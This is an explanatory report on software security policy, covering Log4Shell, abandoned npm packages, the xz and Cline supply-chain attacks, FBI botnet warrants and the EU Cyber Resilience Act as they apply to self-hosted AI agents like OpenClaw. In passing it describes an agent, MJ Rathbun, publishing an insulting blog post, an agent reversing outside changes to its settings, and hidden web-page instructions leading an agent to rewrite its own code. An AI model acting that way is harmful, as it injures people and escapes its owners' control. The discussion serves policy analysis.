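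In 2017, an anonymous individual went much further with BrickerBot, a program that broke into insecure devices and corrupted their storage so that they stopped working. Its author presented it as a defence against botnets like Mirai and claimed to have disabled millions of devices. In one respect this was more effective than anything the FBI has done, because a disabled camera can't be infected again and its owner has to replace it, even if they would never have updated it.

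But the author decided alone which devices deserved to be destroyed, and no court could examine the decision. The owners had no notice and often no way to reverse the damage. Somebody who disables a router also does not know what depends on it, which might be a shop's card reader or an elderly person's alarm. The FBI used some of the same techniques as the criminals to get into devices, but the court's permission, the testing, the notice to owners and their ability to undo the changes distinguish it from a vigilante. An operation that lacked most of these safeguards would be hard to defend even if a government carried it out.

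### Would the same reasoning cover an AI agent?

The strongest moral argument for resetting a router is that its owner would almost certainly agree. An agent's owner, by contrast, chose to install it and wants it to run. Whether an outsider may interfere therefore depends on whether the agent is hijacked, merely out of date, or harming people while doing what its owner wants.

If attackers used the January flaw to take over thousands of OpenClaw installations and added a program that relayed their traffic, the result would resemble the KV Botnet. The attackers would have damaged computers without authorization, probably in far more than five districts, and the owners would want the attackers gone. A warrant to delete the added program and block the attackers' access would fit both the existing rule and Edgar's narrower proposal. Switching off the agents altogether would not fit his proposal,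 because it would interfere with the owners' legitimate use of them.

The operation would be harder to carry out on agents than on routers, however. Only infected routers responded to the KV Botnet commands that the FBI sent, so other routers were unaffected. If attackers changed an agent's instructions or memory instead of adding a program, the FBI might have nothing so distinctive to look for. The changes would also be in files that contain the owner's notes and instructions. The FBI might have to read those to find out which lines to delete, and it could no longer promise to leave the owner's content alone.

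Testing would also be less reassuring for agents than for routers. The FBI could test its commands on every common model of hacked router, but two OpenClaw installations may have different skills, and an agent may have rewritten parts of its own code. An agent that monitors its own settings might treat the FBI's change as a fault and reverse it.

The rule does not cover an outdated agent that nobody has hacked, because nobody has damaged it. Even with the KV Botnet routers, which criminals had already taken over, the FBI told the court that it did not want permission to install software. Researchers reported new flaws in OpenClaw so often that nearly every copy a few weeks old was vulnerable to something, so permission to update every outdated agent would amount to permission to alter most agents. It would also override owners who had postponed an update for a good reason. Waiting for a break-in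 is arguably too cautious, since the repair may come too late to protect the owner's keys. But automatic security updates that owners can refuse would achieve much of the benefit of forced updates without anyone having to break into the agents to install them.

MJ Rathbun is a harmful agent that its owner wanted to run. As far as anyone knows, no intruder had taken it over, so the botnet rule would not apply to the owner's machine. Publishing an insulting blog post is also generally not a crime in the United States. A victim could sue or ask GitHub to suspend the account.

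If such an agent committed a crime, such as breaking into other people's computers, the police could seek an ordinary warrant against its operator. A second provision of the 2016 amendment, for cases where someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, could apply to an operator hiding behind a relay. But the operator would then be a suspect, entitled to challenge the evidence in court, and a judge should not treat the search as help for an unsuspecting victim. Edgar's fear that the government might delete whatever code it considers illegal is most relevant here. Officials could easily see an agent that criticises them as harmful, and its owner would not agree to its removal.

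Outsiders often can't tell these cases apart. For example, readers of MJ Rathbun's attack could not have ruled out a hijacking. Investigators would have to find out whether an agent had been hijacked before they knew which kind of warrant to request, so a quick remote fix is much less practical than it was for routers with a known infection.

### The router ban that would have stopped updates

While the FBI was repairing old routers, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) nearly cut off patches for millions of them. On March 23, 2026, the FCC added all foreign-produced consumer routers to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models could no longer be approved for sale in the United States unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security granted an exemption. As the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers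 to Covered List* (2026), "production" includes design and development as well as manufacturing, so the ban reaches well beyond Chinese brands.

People could keep the routers they had, and shops could go on selling approved models. But a rule the FCC had revised the previous October prohibited changes to any approved equipment that was later added to the list, and a software update can count as a change. Without an exception, makers could not have sent security patches to routers already in people's homes, and the ban would have made those routers more dangerous over time.

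The same day, the FCC issued a waiver that lasted until at least March 1, 2027 and allowed updates that protect consumers. The technology industry opposed the cutoff, according to The Record's *FCC pushes ban on security updates for foreign-made routers, drones to 2029*. In May, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) extended the waiver until at least January 1, 2029 and expanded it to cover some larger software changes, which makers must document and test.

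The ban has narrowed as companies obtain exemptions. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* that ASUS can introduce new foreign-made models until March 2028, while TP-Link still had no approval in September. Zyxel and EnGenius have also won approval for specific products, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

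The government justified the ban partly by citing the Chinese hackers behind the KV Botnet. But nearly all the routers in that botnet came from two American companies, Cisco and Netgear, and the FBI thought the hackers had probably chosen those routers because they no longer received updates. Many of them may have been made abroad, in which case the ban would cover similar new ones. The ban does nothing about old routers, though, and if it makes new ones scarcer or more expensive, people may keep their old ones longer.

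The waiver also permits updates but does not require anyone to write them. The FCC office plans to recommend that the commission adopt a permanent exception. If the commission does not adopt one and the waiver expires in January 2029, makers will have to stop patching even routers they still want to support, including some less than three years old.

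## Abandoned open-source software and updates that carry attacks

Open-source software can stop getting security updates without any action by a regulator, because nobody has to keep writing them. More often, a fix exists but people don't use it. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that about 95% of the vulnerable open-source components programmers downloaded already had a safer version, and only around 0.5% had no fix. Getting people to install a fix is a different problem from finding someone to write one. Solving either carries a risk, because a system that delivers updates quickly to many machines can deliver an attack just as quickly.

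### Log4Shell, four years later

Log4j is a free library of ready-made code that programmers build into Java programs to keep a record of what the programs do. In December 2021, the public learned of a flaw in it called Log4Shell, which let an outsider take over a program by sending it text that the program would record. The maintainers released a fix almost immediately, and several more that month because the first was incomplete.

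Many companies did not know they had Log4j. Suppose a shop buys a stock-control program. The program's maker built it on a framework, the framework uses a search library, and the search library uses Log4j. Java programs often pack all their libraries into one file, so a scan of the shop's computers for Log4j might find nothing. The shop also has to wait for the makers of the search library, the framework and the program to adopt the fix in turn. If each has a 90% chance of doing so, only about 73% of such shops ever receive it.

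Sonatype runs Maven Central, the main download site for Java libraries, so it can count who still downloads old versions of Log4j. It also sells tools for avoiding those versions. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives Sonatype's earlier figures, and ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* adds Contrast Security's count of running programs.

| When | What was counted | Share vulnerable |
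|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Log4j downloads | 40% |
| 2024 | Log4j downloads | 13% |
| Late 2024 | Java applications in use | 12% |
| 2025 | Log4j downloads | 13% |

The share stopped falling at 13% in 2025. It would have reached 7 or 8% if it had kept falling as it did between 2022 and 2024. This is much as the formula for lingering flaws predicts when some people never update, but the share counts new downloads. As with Ollama, people were still downloading a flawed version long after the fix.

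Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) reports 299,643,258 total downloads for the year, so about 39 million were vulnerable. Automated systems often download the same library again each time they rebuild a program, so this figure doesn't measure the number of vulnerable programs. The vulnerable share ranged from 29% in India and 28% in China to 9% in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*. The fixed version is free everywhere, so the differences probably come from how programmers work. Sonatype blames habits such as never revisiting a library once it works, as well as security tools that issue long lists of warnings without naming the version to install.

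Sometimes a fix exists but users cannot easily get it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in their working code but not in any released version. Searching for these gaps used to be very hard and is now easy. Attackers can search too, because the fixed code is public.

### Packages that nobody maintains

The most careful count of abandoned software covers npm, the registry that also distributes OpenClaw. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues examined 28,100 packages that reached 10,000 monthly downloads at least once between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its owner had announced that it was, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years of none. By this definition, 4,108 packages (15%)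 became abandoned during those six years.

The true number of abandoned packages is probably higher, because the test misses projects that decline gradually and the inactivity rule could detect only packages that became inactive in the middle two years. Popularity offered little protection against abandonment, since the abandoned packages had about as many downloads as the others.

Other studies give much larger numbers because they define abandonment more broadly. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) classed about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages as abandoned, but it did not separate them from packages that were finished. Many npm packages are a few lines long and may never need another change. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) found that about one in four Java libraries did not last beyond the year they were created,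 though such short-lived libraries may have few users.

Standard checks can miss abandoned software because they compare the installed version with the newest one. A package whose developers quit years ago passes, since there is no newer version. In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty (2026) examined how much work continued on 9,918 packages that seemed up to date in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and rated 62% of them as high-risk.

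That figure is probably too high. More than a quarter of the packages in the study had no record of earlier work, and Panter and Eisty treated these as idle for ten years. Leaving them out could lower the share to as little as 45%. When tested without data on whether projects had formally closed, the score flagged 91% of closed projects but also 55% of the rest. A high-risk rating is therefore a reason to look at a package more closely, but does not prove that its maintainers have abandoned it.

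Miller and colleagues also estimate that about 283,000 public GitHub projects directly used one of the abandoned npm packages when its maintainers stopped, and that about 78,000 of those projects were still active afterwards. They followed a sample of the active projects until September 2023 and compared how they responded to the abandonment with how other projects responded to new releases.

| What happened to the package | Projects that responded | Average delay among those that did |
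|---|---|---|
| Its maintainers abandoned it | 18% removed it | 13.5 months |
| It had an ordinary update | 17% installed it | 10.5 months |
| It had a security fix | 44% installed it | 8.5 months |

If the sample is representative, roughly 64,000 active projects kept a package that nobody was maintaining. The comparison covers only projects where somebody had to act, and many others accept compatible new versions automatically and got the security fix at once. But no automatic update can replace an abandoned package, because somebody has to choose a substitute and adapt the program to it.

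When maintainers announced that they had stopped working on a package, projects using it were 1.58 times as likely to remove it at any given time as when the package just went quiet. Such a notice takes a few minutes to write. Only about 19 active projects on average directly used an abandoned package, so a departing maintainer could even contact many of them individually.

Keeping an abandoned package can be reasonable. The 22 maintainers interviewed for *Designing Abandabot* cared about how deeply the package was built into their project, how important its function was, whether alternatives existed and whether outside pressures forced them to act. Maintainers can probably wait to replace a small package that formats dates, but they need to act promptly if the package handles passwords.

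Sonatype's 0.5% figure may understate how common abandonment is, because it includes only components with a known flaw. If nobody examines a package, its flaws will not appear in the statistics.

### When the update does the damage

In 2024, an attack on a project called xz exploited both parts of the obvious advice: to install updates quickly and to find new maintainers for neglected projects.

Xz is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Its longtime maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid and had said publicly that he had limited time and energy for it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions. Other accounts with little other history, possibly accomplices, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a backdoor. It would have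 let whoever held the right key run commands on many Linux machines through their remote-login service.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He published the discovery on March 29, about five weeks after the first bad release. By then the backdoor had reached test and fast-moving versions of Linux, but not the stable ones that most servers use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

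The attacker who targeted Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, was much less patient. On February 17, 2026, the attacker used a stolen publishing token, a key that authorises new releases, to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm, according to The Hacker News (2026). The only change was an added line that installed OpenClaw on the developer's machine. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later, marked the altered version as one to avoid and revoked the token, according to the advisory on OSV, a public database of software flaws.

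*Supply Chain Attack Secretly Installs OpenClaw for Cline Users* (2026) reports that the altered version of Cline had more than 4,000 downloads, though some people may have downloaded it more than once. OpenClaw is not malicious, and a new copy does little until someone connects it to a model, but the attacker could have installed anything. Updating Cline would not have removed OpenClaw, which is a separate program, so some developers may have an agent framework on their machines that they never chose and will never update.

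Cline was part of a larger trend. Sonatype (2026) reported in January that malicious open-source packages had increased by 75% and that its researchers had analysed more than 1.2 million of them.

An update can also cause major damage without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that made Windows computers crash, many of them every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to stay one or two versions behind as a precaution, but they received the faulty file too because that setting applied only to the program, not to its data files.

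### Which safeguards would have helped

Software projects use five main safeguards against bad updates. A cryptographic signature shows that a release comes from someone who holds the project's key. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the public source code and get exactly the same file as the official release, so they can detect a hidden addition by comparing the two files. A rule requiring several approvers stops one person from publishing alone. A staged rollout sends an update to a few machines before the rest, and a rollback returns machines to the previous version.

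| Safeguard | The xz backdoor | The hijacked Cline release | The CrowdStrike crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | No help, because the attacker was entitled to sign | Prevents it if the signing key is separate from the stolen token and installers check | No help, because the file was genuine |
| Reproducible build | Some help, if people compare the release with the public code | Exposes the added line, but only after publication | No help |
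| Several approvers | Some help, if the second person is independent and looks closely | Prevents it if the registry insists on a second person | Little help without a test on a real machine |
| Staged rollout | Little help, because the backdoor was hard to notice | Reaches fewer machines | Prevents most of the damage |
| Rollback | Removes the backdoor but not anything intruders did with it | Leaves OpenClaw in place | Comes too late for machines that cannot start |

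Signatures, the most familiar protection, would not have helped in two of these three cases. They show who released the software, but not whether that person is honest or has made a mistake. Reproducible builds would have been more useful against xz, because part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source. Someone would still have had to compare the two, since rebuilding the program from the release files would have reproduced the backdoor.

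Cline's sensible fix was to start publishing releases through an automated GitHub process that gets temporary permission each time, so there is no long-lasting token to steal. The process also records which code it used. An attacker who took over the process could still publish a malicious version.

A staged release would have helped CrowdStrike most. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, the crash would have hit about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for these files.

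Waiting before installing an update gives an individual owner similar protection. Waiting a day would have avoided both the Cline release and the CrowdStrike file, but waiting a month would not have been enough for xz. If every CrowdStrike customer had waited a day, they would all have crashed a day later. Waiting works only if somebody else installs the update first, or if researchers examine it without installing it.

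Delaying updates also leaves known flaws open for longer, which is a growing risk. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, sometimes making it pointless to keep the details secret until a release is ready. A project could delay urgent security fixes for less time than ordinary updates. However, an attacker who controlled the project would label a malicious release as urgent, so releases with the shorter delay would need a second approver.

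Few volunteer projects have all of these protections. The data transfer program curl, which has billions of installations, has several. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists signed and reproducible releases among the measures curl's maintainers use. They also avoid changes that would break programs relying on curl, so users have less reason to put off an update. Avoiding such changes is harder for agent frameworks, whose developers are still changing basic parts of the design.

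### Who takes over

In *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a 2014 keynote at the Black Hat conference, the security specialist Dan Geer proposed that a company that stops supporting a program should have to release the source code so that others can maintain it. According to Linux Today's *Buy All the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, Geer compared abandoned software with other abandoned property. The authorities impound a car left on the road, and a bank takes control of an abandoned account, but when updates for Windows XP ended, nobody else could supply them.

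A reader commenting on LWN's *Geer* (2013) objected to an earlier version of the idea, pointing out that plenty of people run obsolete versions of open-source programs, so publishing the code of Windows XP would not make its users upgrade. It would also help attackers find flaws, and they might do so faster than volunteers could repair them. The objection is strongest where fixes exist but users don't install them. It is weaker where skilled users want to repair a program and only the owner prevents them, as with an expensive machine whose maker has shut down.

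Geer's rule adds almost nothing when the code is already open. Anyone may copy an abandoned npm package, repair it and publish the result under a new name (a fork). But the departing maintainer still controls updates under the old name, so existing users will not receive the repair unless they hear about the fork and switch.

For open-source software, the equivalent of Geer's proposal would therefore be to open the channel by letting a registry give an abandoned name to someone willing to maintain it. Both npm and the Python registry have procedures for this, but *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* says they routinely take longer than making a fork. It also describes projects whose exhausted maintainers still approve small corrections but can't face anything difficult. These projects look active, so a registry would have no clear grounds to step in.

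Registries have good reasons to be slow to reassign an abandoned package's name. Whoever receives the name can send code to every machine that updates the package automatically, and attackers have taken over abandoned packages before. Jia Tan had done years of useful work and would probably have passed any reasonable check of a candidate's record. The original owner may also return, or may have a good reason for leaving the project alone.

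When a package changes maintainer, a registry could reduce the risk by notifying users, requiring a second, independent approver for the first few releases, and pausing automatic updates until each user accepts the new maintainer. Pausing updates would have a serious drawback, because users who never respond would stop getting fixes. Requiring a second approver seems better for widely used packages, if someone pays for the approver's time.

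Handing a project to an organisation also makes it less dependent on one person. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) recommends that volunteers form groups to maintain abandoned packages. OpenClaw has its Foundation, and EU law is beginning to give such stewards some duties. Panter and Eisty cite earlier research in which 41% of successful projects consistently attracted new core developers to replace those who left, so many projects will not find replacements by themselves.

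OpenClaw's skills are more likely to be abandoned than OpenClaw itself, because many skill authors probably wrote one to solve a temporary problem. ClawHub could mark skills whose authors have disappeared. The npm results suggest this would lead some people to remove them. Letting strangers adopt those skills would carry the same risk as giving away an abandoned npm package name.

### AI and the maintainers' backlog

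AI has made flaws much easier to find, which benefits maintainers only if they can keep up. According to Stenberg, curl's lead developer, the project at first received AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, some with invented evidence of a crash. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports. The quality then improved, he says, and the maintainers began to receive large numbers of reports that were mostly accurate about the code but often wrong about whether a bug mattered for security. Several people using the same tools would report the same bug.

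Each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer because maintainers can't dismiss them quickly. Few come with a fix. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning that AI coding tools also give maintainers more contributions to review while many projects lack reliable funding. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) finds that these tools also increase the work of keeping components up to date.

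Several companies have started paying for some of this work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six projects. The title's claim is only partly true of curl, where Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed the flaw. Checking the findings first may save such a project more time than supplying a patch.

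*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes wider industry efforts to secure open-source software, and OpenClaw's audit came from a similar programme. In October, a large share of the world's websites went down in an incident linked to PHP, the programming language behind nearly 70% of sites. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) cites the incident to argue for more funding for the people who maintain such software.

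Famous projects with active maintainers are the easiest to help. An abandoned package has nobody to receive a private report, and an AI-written fix will not reach its users unless someone who controls the package's name publishes it. AI makes flaws easier to find in both kinds of software, so it could make abandoned software more dangerous even while it makes maintained software safer.

It is still unclear whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. On November 3, 2026, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, adds that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency's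 *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI.

These statements are compatible because, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes.

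This suggests that in late 2026, getting people to install existing fixes would stop more attacks than finding new flaws to repair. But the NCSC may be missing quieter attackers, since it says current tools are noisy and easy to detect. Its advice is also for organisations, many of which employ someone to look after their computers, whereas a person running an agent at home has to do this alone. If part of that agent has no maintainer, good practice is to replace it, but fewer than one in five of the active npm projects did so.

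## Laws that require secure defaults and security updates

Someone who runs an agent at home has no IT department to install fixes or replace abandoned parts. Owners of cameras and routers have the same problem, and several governments have responded by putting duties on sellers. California and the UK began with narrow rules for devices. The European Union has since passed a much broader law that also covers software and requires many products to install security updates automatically. But that law mostly exempts software that people give away, and operators get OpenClaw for free.

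### California and the UK

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) took effect on January 1, 2020. It covers any physical object that can connect to the internet and has an internet or Bluetooth address. The maker must add "reasonable" security features that suit the device and the information it handles. The law is specific about what counts as reasonable only for devices that people can log in to from outside the home network. Their makers can either give each device its own password or make the owner set up a new login before first use. Either measure would have made Mirai's list of factory passwords much less useful.

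The law does not require makers to fix flaws, accept reports of them or disclose how long they will support a device. An earlier draft from the California Legislature would have required them to notify buyers directly about security patches, but the final version left this out. The current text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, also lets makers comply by earning a security label under a scheme that follows criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and includes an outside test, inspection or certification.

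The UK's rules, made under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, took effect on April 29, 2024. A consumer device must have its own password or let the owner choose one, and makers can't use an easily guessed pattern such as a simple counter. Makers must publish a contact for reporting security problems and say when people who report them can expect a reply. They must also publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. The rules don't set a minimum length for this period, so a maker can comply by publishing a very short one.

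| | California | UK | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique to each device, or a new login at first use | Unique to each device, or chosen by the owner | Secure default configuration and suitable access controls |
| Reporting of flaws to the maker | No rule | Published contact and response times | Published contact and a disclosure policy |
| Support period | No rule | Maker must publish one | Usually at least five years, with a published end date |
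| Automatic security updates | No rule | No rule | On by default where applicable |
| Software sold without a device | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Largest fine | None set in the law | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |

The two older laws, California's and the UK's, do little about self-hosted agents. Under California's law, device makers have no duty concerning unaffiliated software that a user adds, such as OpenClaw on a Mac mini, and no duty to stop users from modifying the software on their own devices. The UK law exempts desktop and laptop computers, except those designed only for children under 14.

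Public officials enforce the laws in both places. In California, only the attorney general and local government lawyers can bring a case, so the owner of a hacked camera cannot sue under this law. In the UK, the Office for Product Safety and Standards can order a recall or impose a fine.

It is hard to tell how much either law has achieved. Software that Cloudflare classed as Mirai still produced nearly half of the flooding traffic the company blocked in the third quarter of 2026. The password rules don't apply to older cameras or to cameras sold elsewhere, and they don't help against TV boxes that come with malicious software already installed, so this traffic doesn't show that the rules failed. A fair test would compare infection rates for similar devices made before and after the rules. Without one, the best argument for the rules is that Mirai spread by guessing passwords they would have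 prohibited.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), has required reporting of attacks since September 11, 2026, and applies in full from December 11, 2027. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but this was probably a correction because the current version has the same date as the original.

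The European Commission adopted guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026. The guidance isn't legally binding (Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but the authorities that enforce the Act are likely to treat it as their reference point, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu.

The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, if someone supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It applies only to products that users can run themselves, so software that runs only on a provider's servers usually falls outside it, according to Orrick. The Act would therefore cover an agent framework that a company sells, but not a hosted model from an unrelated provider. It might cover both if the company also developed the model and the agent could not work without it.

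A product must come with a secure default configuration and no known exploitable flaws. It must guard against unauthorized access, protect stored data (for example, by encrypting it), and protect its programs and settings from changes the user has not authorized. The last requirement is hard to meet for an agent that can modify its own code, because instructions hidden in a web page might cause it to make such changes.

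Makers must meet these requirements "where applicable", based on their own risk assessment. This gives them some room to argue that a requirement doesn't apply, but Orrick reports that, under the guidance, they should not base the assessment on their costs or their own tolerance for risk. If they can't reduce a risk enough by other means, they may have to change what the product does. A company that could not make its agent resist hidden instructions might therefore have to limit what the agent can do.

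Where applicable, the Act requires products to install security updates automatically by default. Users must be able to opt out easily, see when an update is available and postpone it temporarily. According to the Act's introductory text, this requirement matters most for consumer products and does not apply to components meant for other products, or to products whose users would not expect automatic updates, such as equipment in professional networks where an update could interrupt operations.

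Makers must also provide free security updates and, where technically feasible, keep them separate from new features. Once a fix is available, they must describe the flaw and help users deal with it. They can delay the description until users have had a chance to install the fix if publishing it sooner would be too dangerous. A maker bound by these rules would have needed a good reason to release a fix as quietly as Ollama's developers did in February 2026, and could not have delayed the description for long.

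**Support period.** Makers must handle flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people can be expected to use the product if that is shorter. Products that last longer need longer support, and the Act gives routers and operating systems as examples. A company that starts selling an agent in March 2028 and expects people to use it for five years would have to fix flaws until at least March 2033. A fix released in January 2033 would have to remain available until January 2043.

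The exception for short-lived products could matter a lot for agents, because a company might argue that nobody will still be using its agent in two years. OpenClaw is only a year old. If makers in some category promise too little support, the Commission can set a minimum support period for that category.

Makers must fix the latest version but don't have to fix older ones if users can move to the latest for free and without paying for new hardware or other software. For a project like OpenClaw, which has often released a new version every day or two, fixing every old version would be nearly impossible.

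Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends, and the product should notify them when that date arrives, if technically feasible. The product can keep running afterwards. The Act encourages makers to release the source code when support ends, either to the public or to another company that will maintain it. This is a voluntary version of Dan Geer's 2014 proposal.

When makers learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, they must inform a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller account within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks of releasing a fix. The same deadlines apply to a serious attack on the maker's own development or release systems, like the one on Cline, except that the final report is due within a month of the fuller account.

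The maker must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. If the maker is too slow, the national team can tell them instead. These reporting duties already apply to products sold before 2027.

### When free software counts as commercial

Whether the Act applies to open-source software depends mainly on whether its publisher makes money from it. Neither regular releases nor company funding makes a project commercial. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), gives examples of which projects the Act covers.

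| What the publisher of free software does | Commercial? |
|---|---|
| Accepts voluntary donations | No |
| Gives security updates only to donors | Yes |
| Offers optional training for a freely available tool | No |
| Sells a version that includes technical support | Yes |
| Gives away a VPN and sells access to extra servers through it | Yes |
| Requires users to let it process their personal data for advertising | Yes |

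Orrick's account of the final guidance is consistent with these examples. The VPN example seems closest to what an AI company might do. If a company gave away an agent framework and sold access to its own model through it, the framework would probably count as commercial. A framework probably would not count as commercial if it worked equally well with any provider's model and its publisher sold no models.

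The data test is unlikely to affect OpenClaw. According to its documentation, the feature statistics OpenClaw collects are anonymous and optional, so users don't have to provide personal data for advertising.

The Act also has to identify who is responsible for a project with hundreds of contributors. According to OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook*, responsibility depends on who publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. Contributing code, or even having technical permission to change the project's files, doesn't by itself make someone responsible.

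The Act gives lighter duties to open-source software stewards. These are legal entities, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for free software that other companies use in their business and keep it viable. A steward has to write a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and, if it is involved in developing the software, report exploited flaws. It does not have to promise five years of support or turn on automatic updates, and the authorities can't fine it.

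Open-source organisations helped to shape the steward category. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* quotes Mike Milinkovich, the head of the Eclipse Foundation, as generally pleased with the outcome. But heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* says the role left it unclear exactly what stewards must do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the final guidance for still not exempting organisations that give only incidental support. This could matter to companies such as OpenAI and Tencent, which give OpenClaw money or staff. Their support may be more than incidental, but the OpenClaw Foundation seems a more natural steward if it controls the releases.

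### One framework, three publishers

Suppose a volunteer gives away an agent framework, a foundation gives away the same code for businesses to build on, and a company sells a product based on it.

| Duty from December 2027 | Volunteer | Foundation | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure default configuration | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic security updates on by default | No | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |
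| Support period | None | None | Usually at least five years |
| Reporting exploited flaws | Voluntary | Yes, if it is involved in development | Yes, within 24 hours |
| Possible fine | None | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

The volunteer can stop working on the framework at any time. If the volunteer starts selling an enhanced version, that version falls under the full Act, while the free one stays outside it. Under the Commission's draft, the volunteer could also sell support together with the software without becoming a manufacturer, as long as the price covered only actual costs, which can include reasonable living expenses.

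The foundation's main new task would be to document how the project handles flaws and show the authorities this document on request. Its duty to report exploited flaws seems to begin in December 2027, because the article on stewards is not among the parts of the Act that took effect early. An authority could press the foundation to fix a dangerous default, but the authority would have little power under the Act if the foundation refused.

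The company has by far the most duties. It has to make its own product secure, including every part it took from someone else, though it doesn't become responsible for the free framework as a separate project. Before using the framework, the company must take reasonable care to check it, for example by looking at the framework's update history and at databases of known flaws. If the company finds a flaw, it must tell the volunteer, fix its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix.

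This could help with abandoned software. If the volunteer quits in the second year, the company still owes its customers at least three more years of fixes. It can write the fixes itself, replace the framework or pay someone to maintain it. Users of the free version may benefit too, but only if somebody still controls its update channel and publishes the company's fix.

Some agents could also face stricter checks because the Act treats "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products, which may need an outside assessment before sale. Whether an agent falls into this category depends on its core function. An agent marketed for controlling lights and speakers might qualify, but one that mainly answers email and can also dim the lights probably would not.

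### How OpenClaw's defaults compare

No authority has decided whether OpenClaw must meet these requirements. If the Foundation publishes it without making money from it, most of them would not apply. How OpenClaw compares with them matters more for a company that wants to sell it unchanged.

| Requirement for a product on sale | What OpenClaw does |
|---|---|
| Security updates install automatically by default | The automatic updater is off by default |
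| Users can easily opt out | One setting turns automatic updates off |
| Users can postpone an update | An administrator can postpone it once, by an hour |
| Users hear about available updates | Notices appear unless the operator turns off the checks |
| Security fixes come separately from new features, where feasible | The extended-stable channel offers this but never installs anything automatically |
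| The default configuration is secure | The gateway accepts only local connections and strangers need approval, but the sandbox is off |
| The product protects stored data | The new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them |

The updater is the clearest mismatch. The company could turn it on before selling the product, but extended-stable, the only channel that separates security fixes from new features, doesn't install updates automatically. The company would probably have to build its own update channel or persuade OpenClaw's maintainers to allow automatic updates on extended-stable.

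The company might argue that its customers don't expect automatic updates. This argument could work for a product sold to businesses that test every new version. It would be weak for an assistant sold to families, because the Act favors automatic updates most strongly for consumer products.

A secure configuration is harder to define for an agent than for a camera. Most people don't need a camera to accept a factory password, but they may have bought an agent to run programs for them. An authority might accept Peter Steinberger's "one trusted person" defence for a programmer's tool but still expect a sandbox in a product for people without technical knowledge.

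### Do people stick with the defaults?

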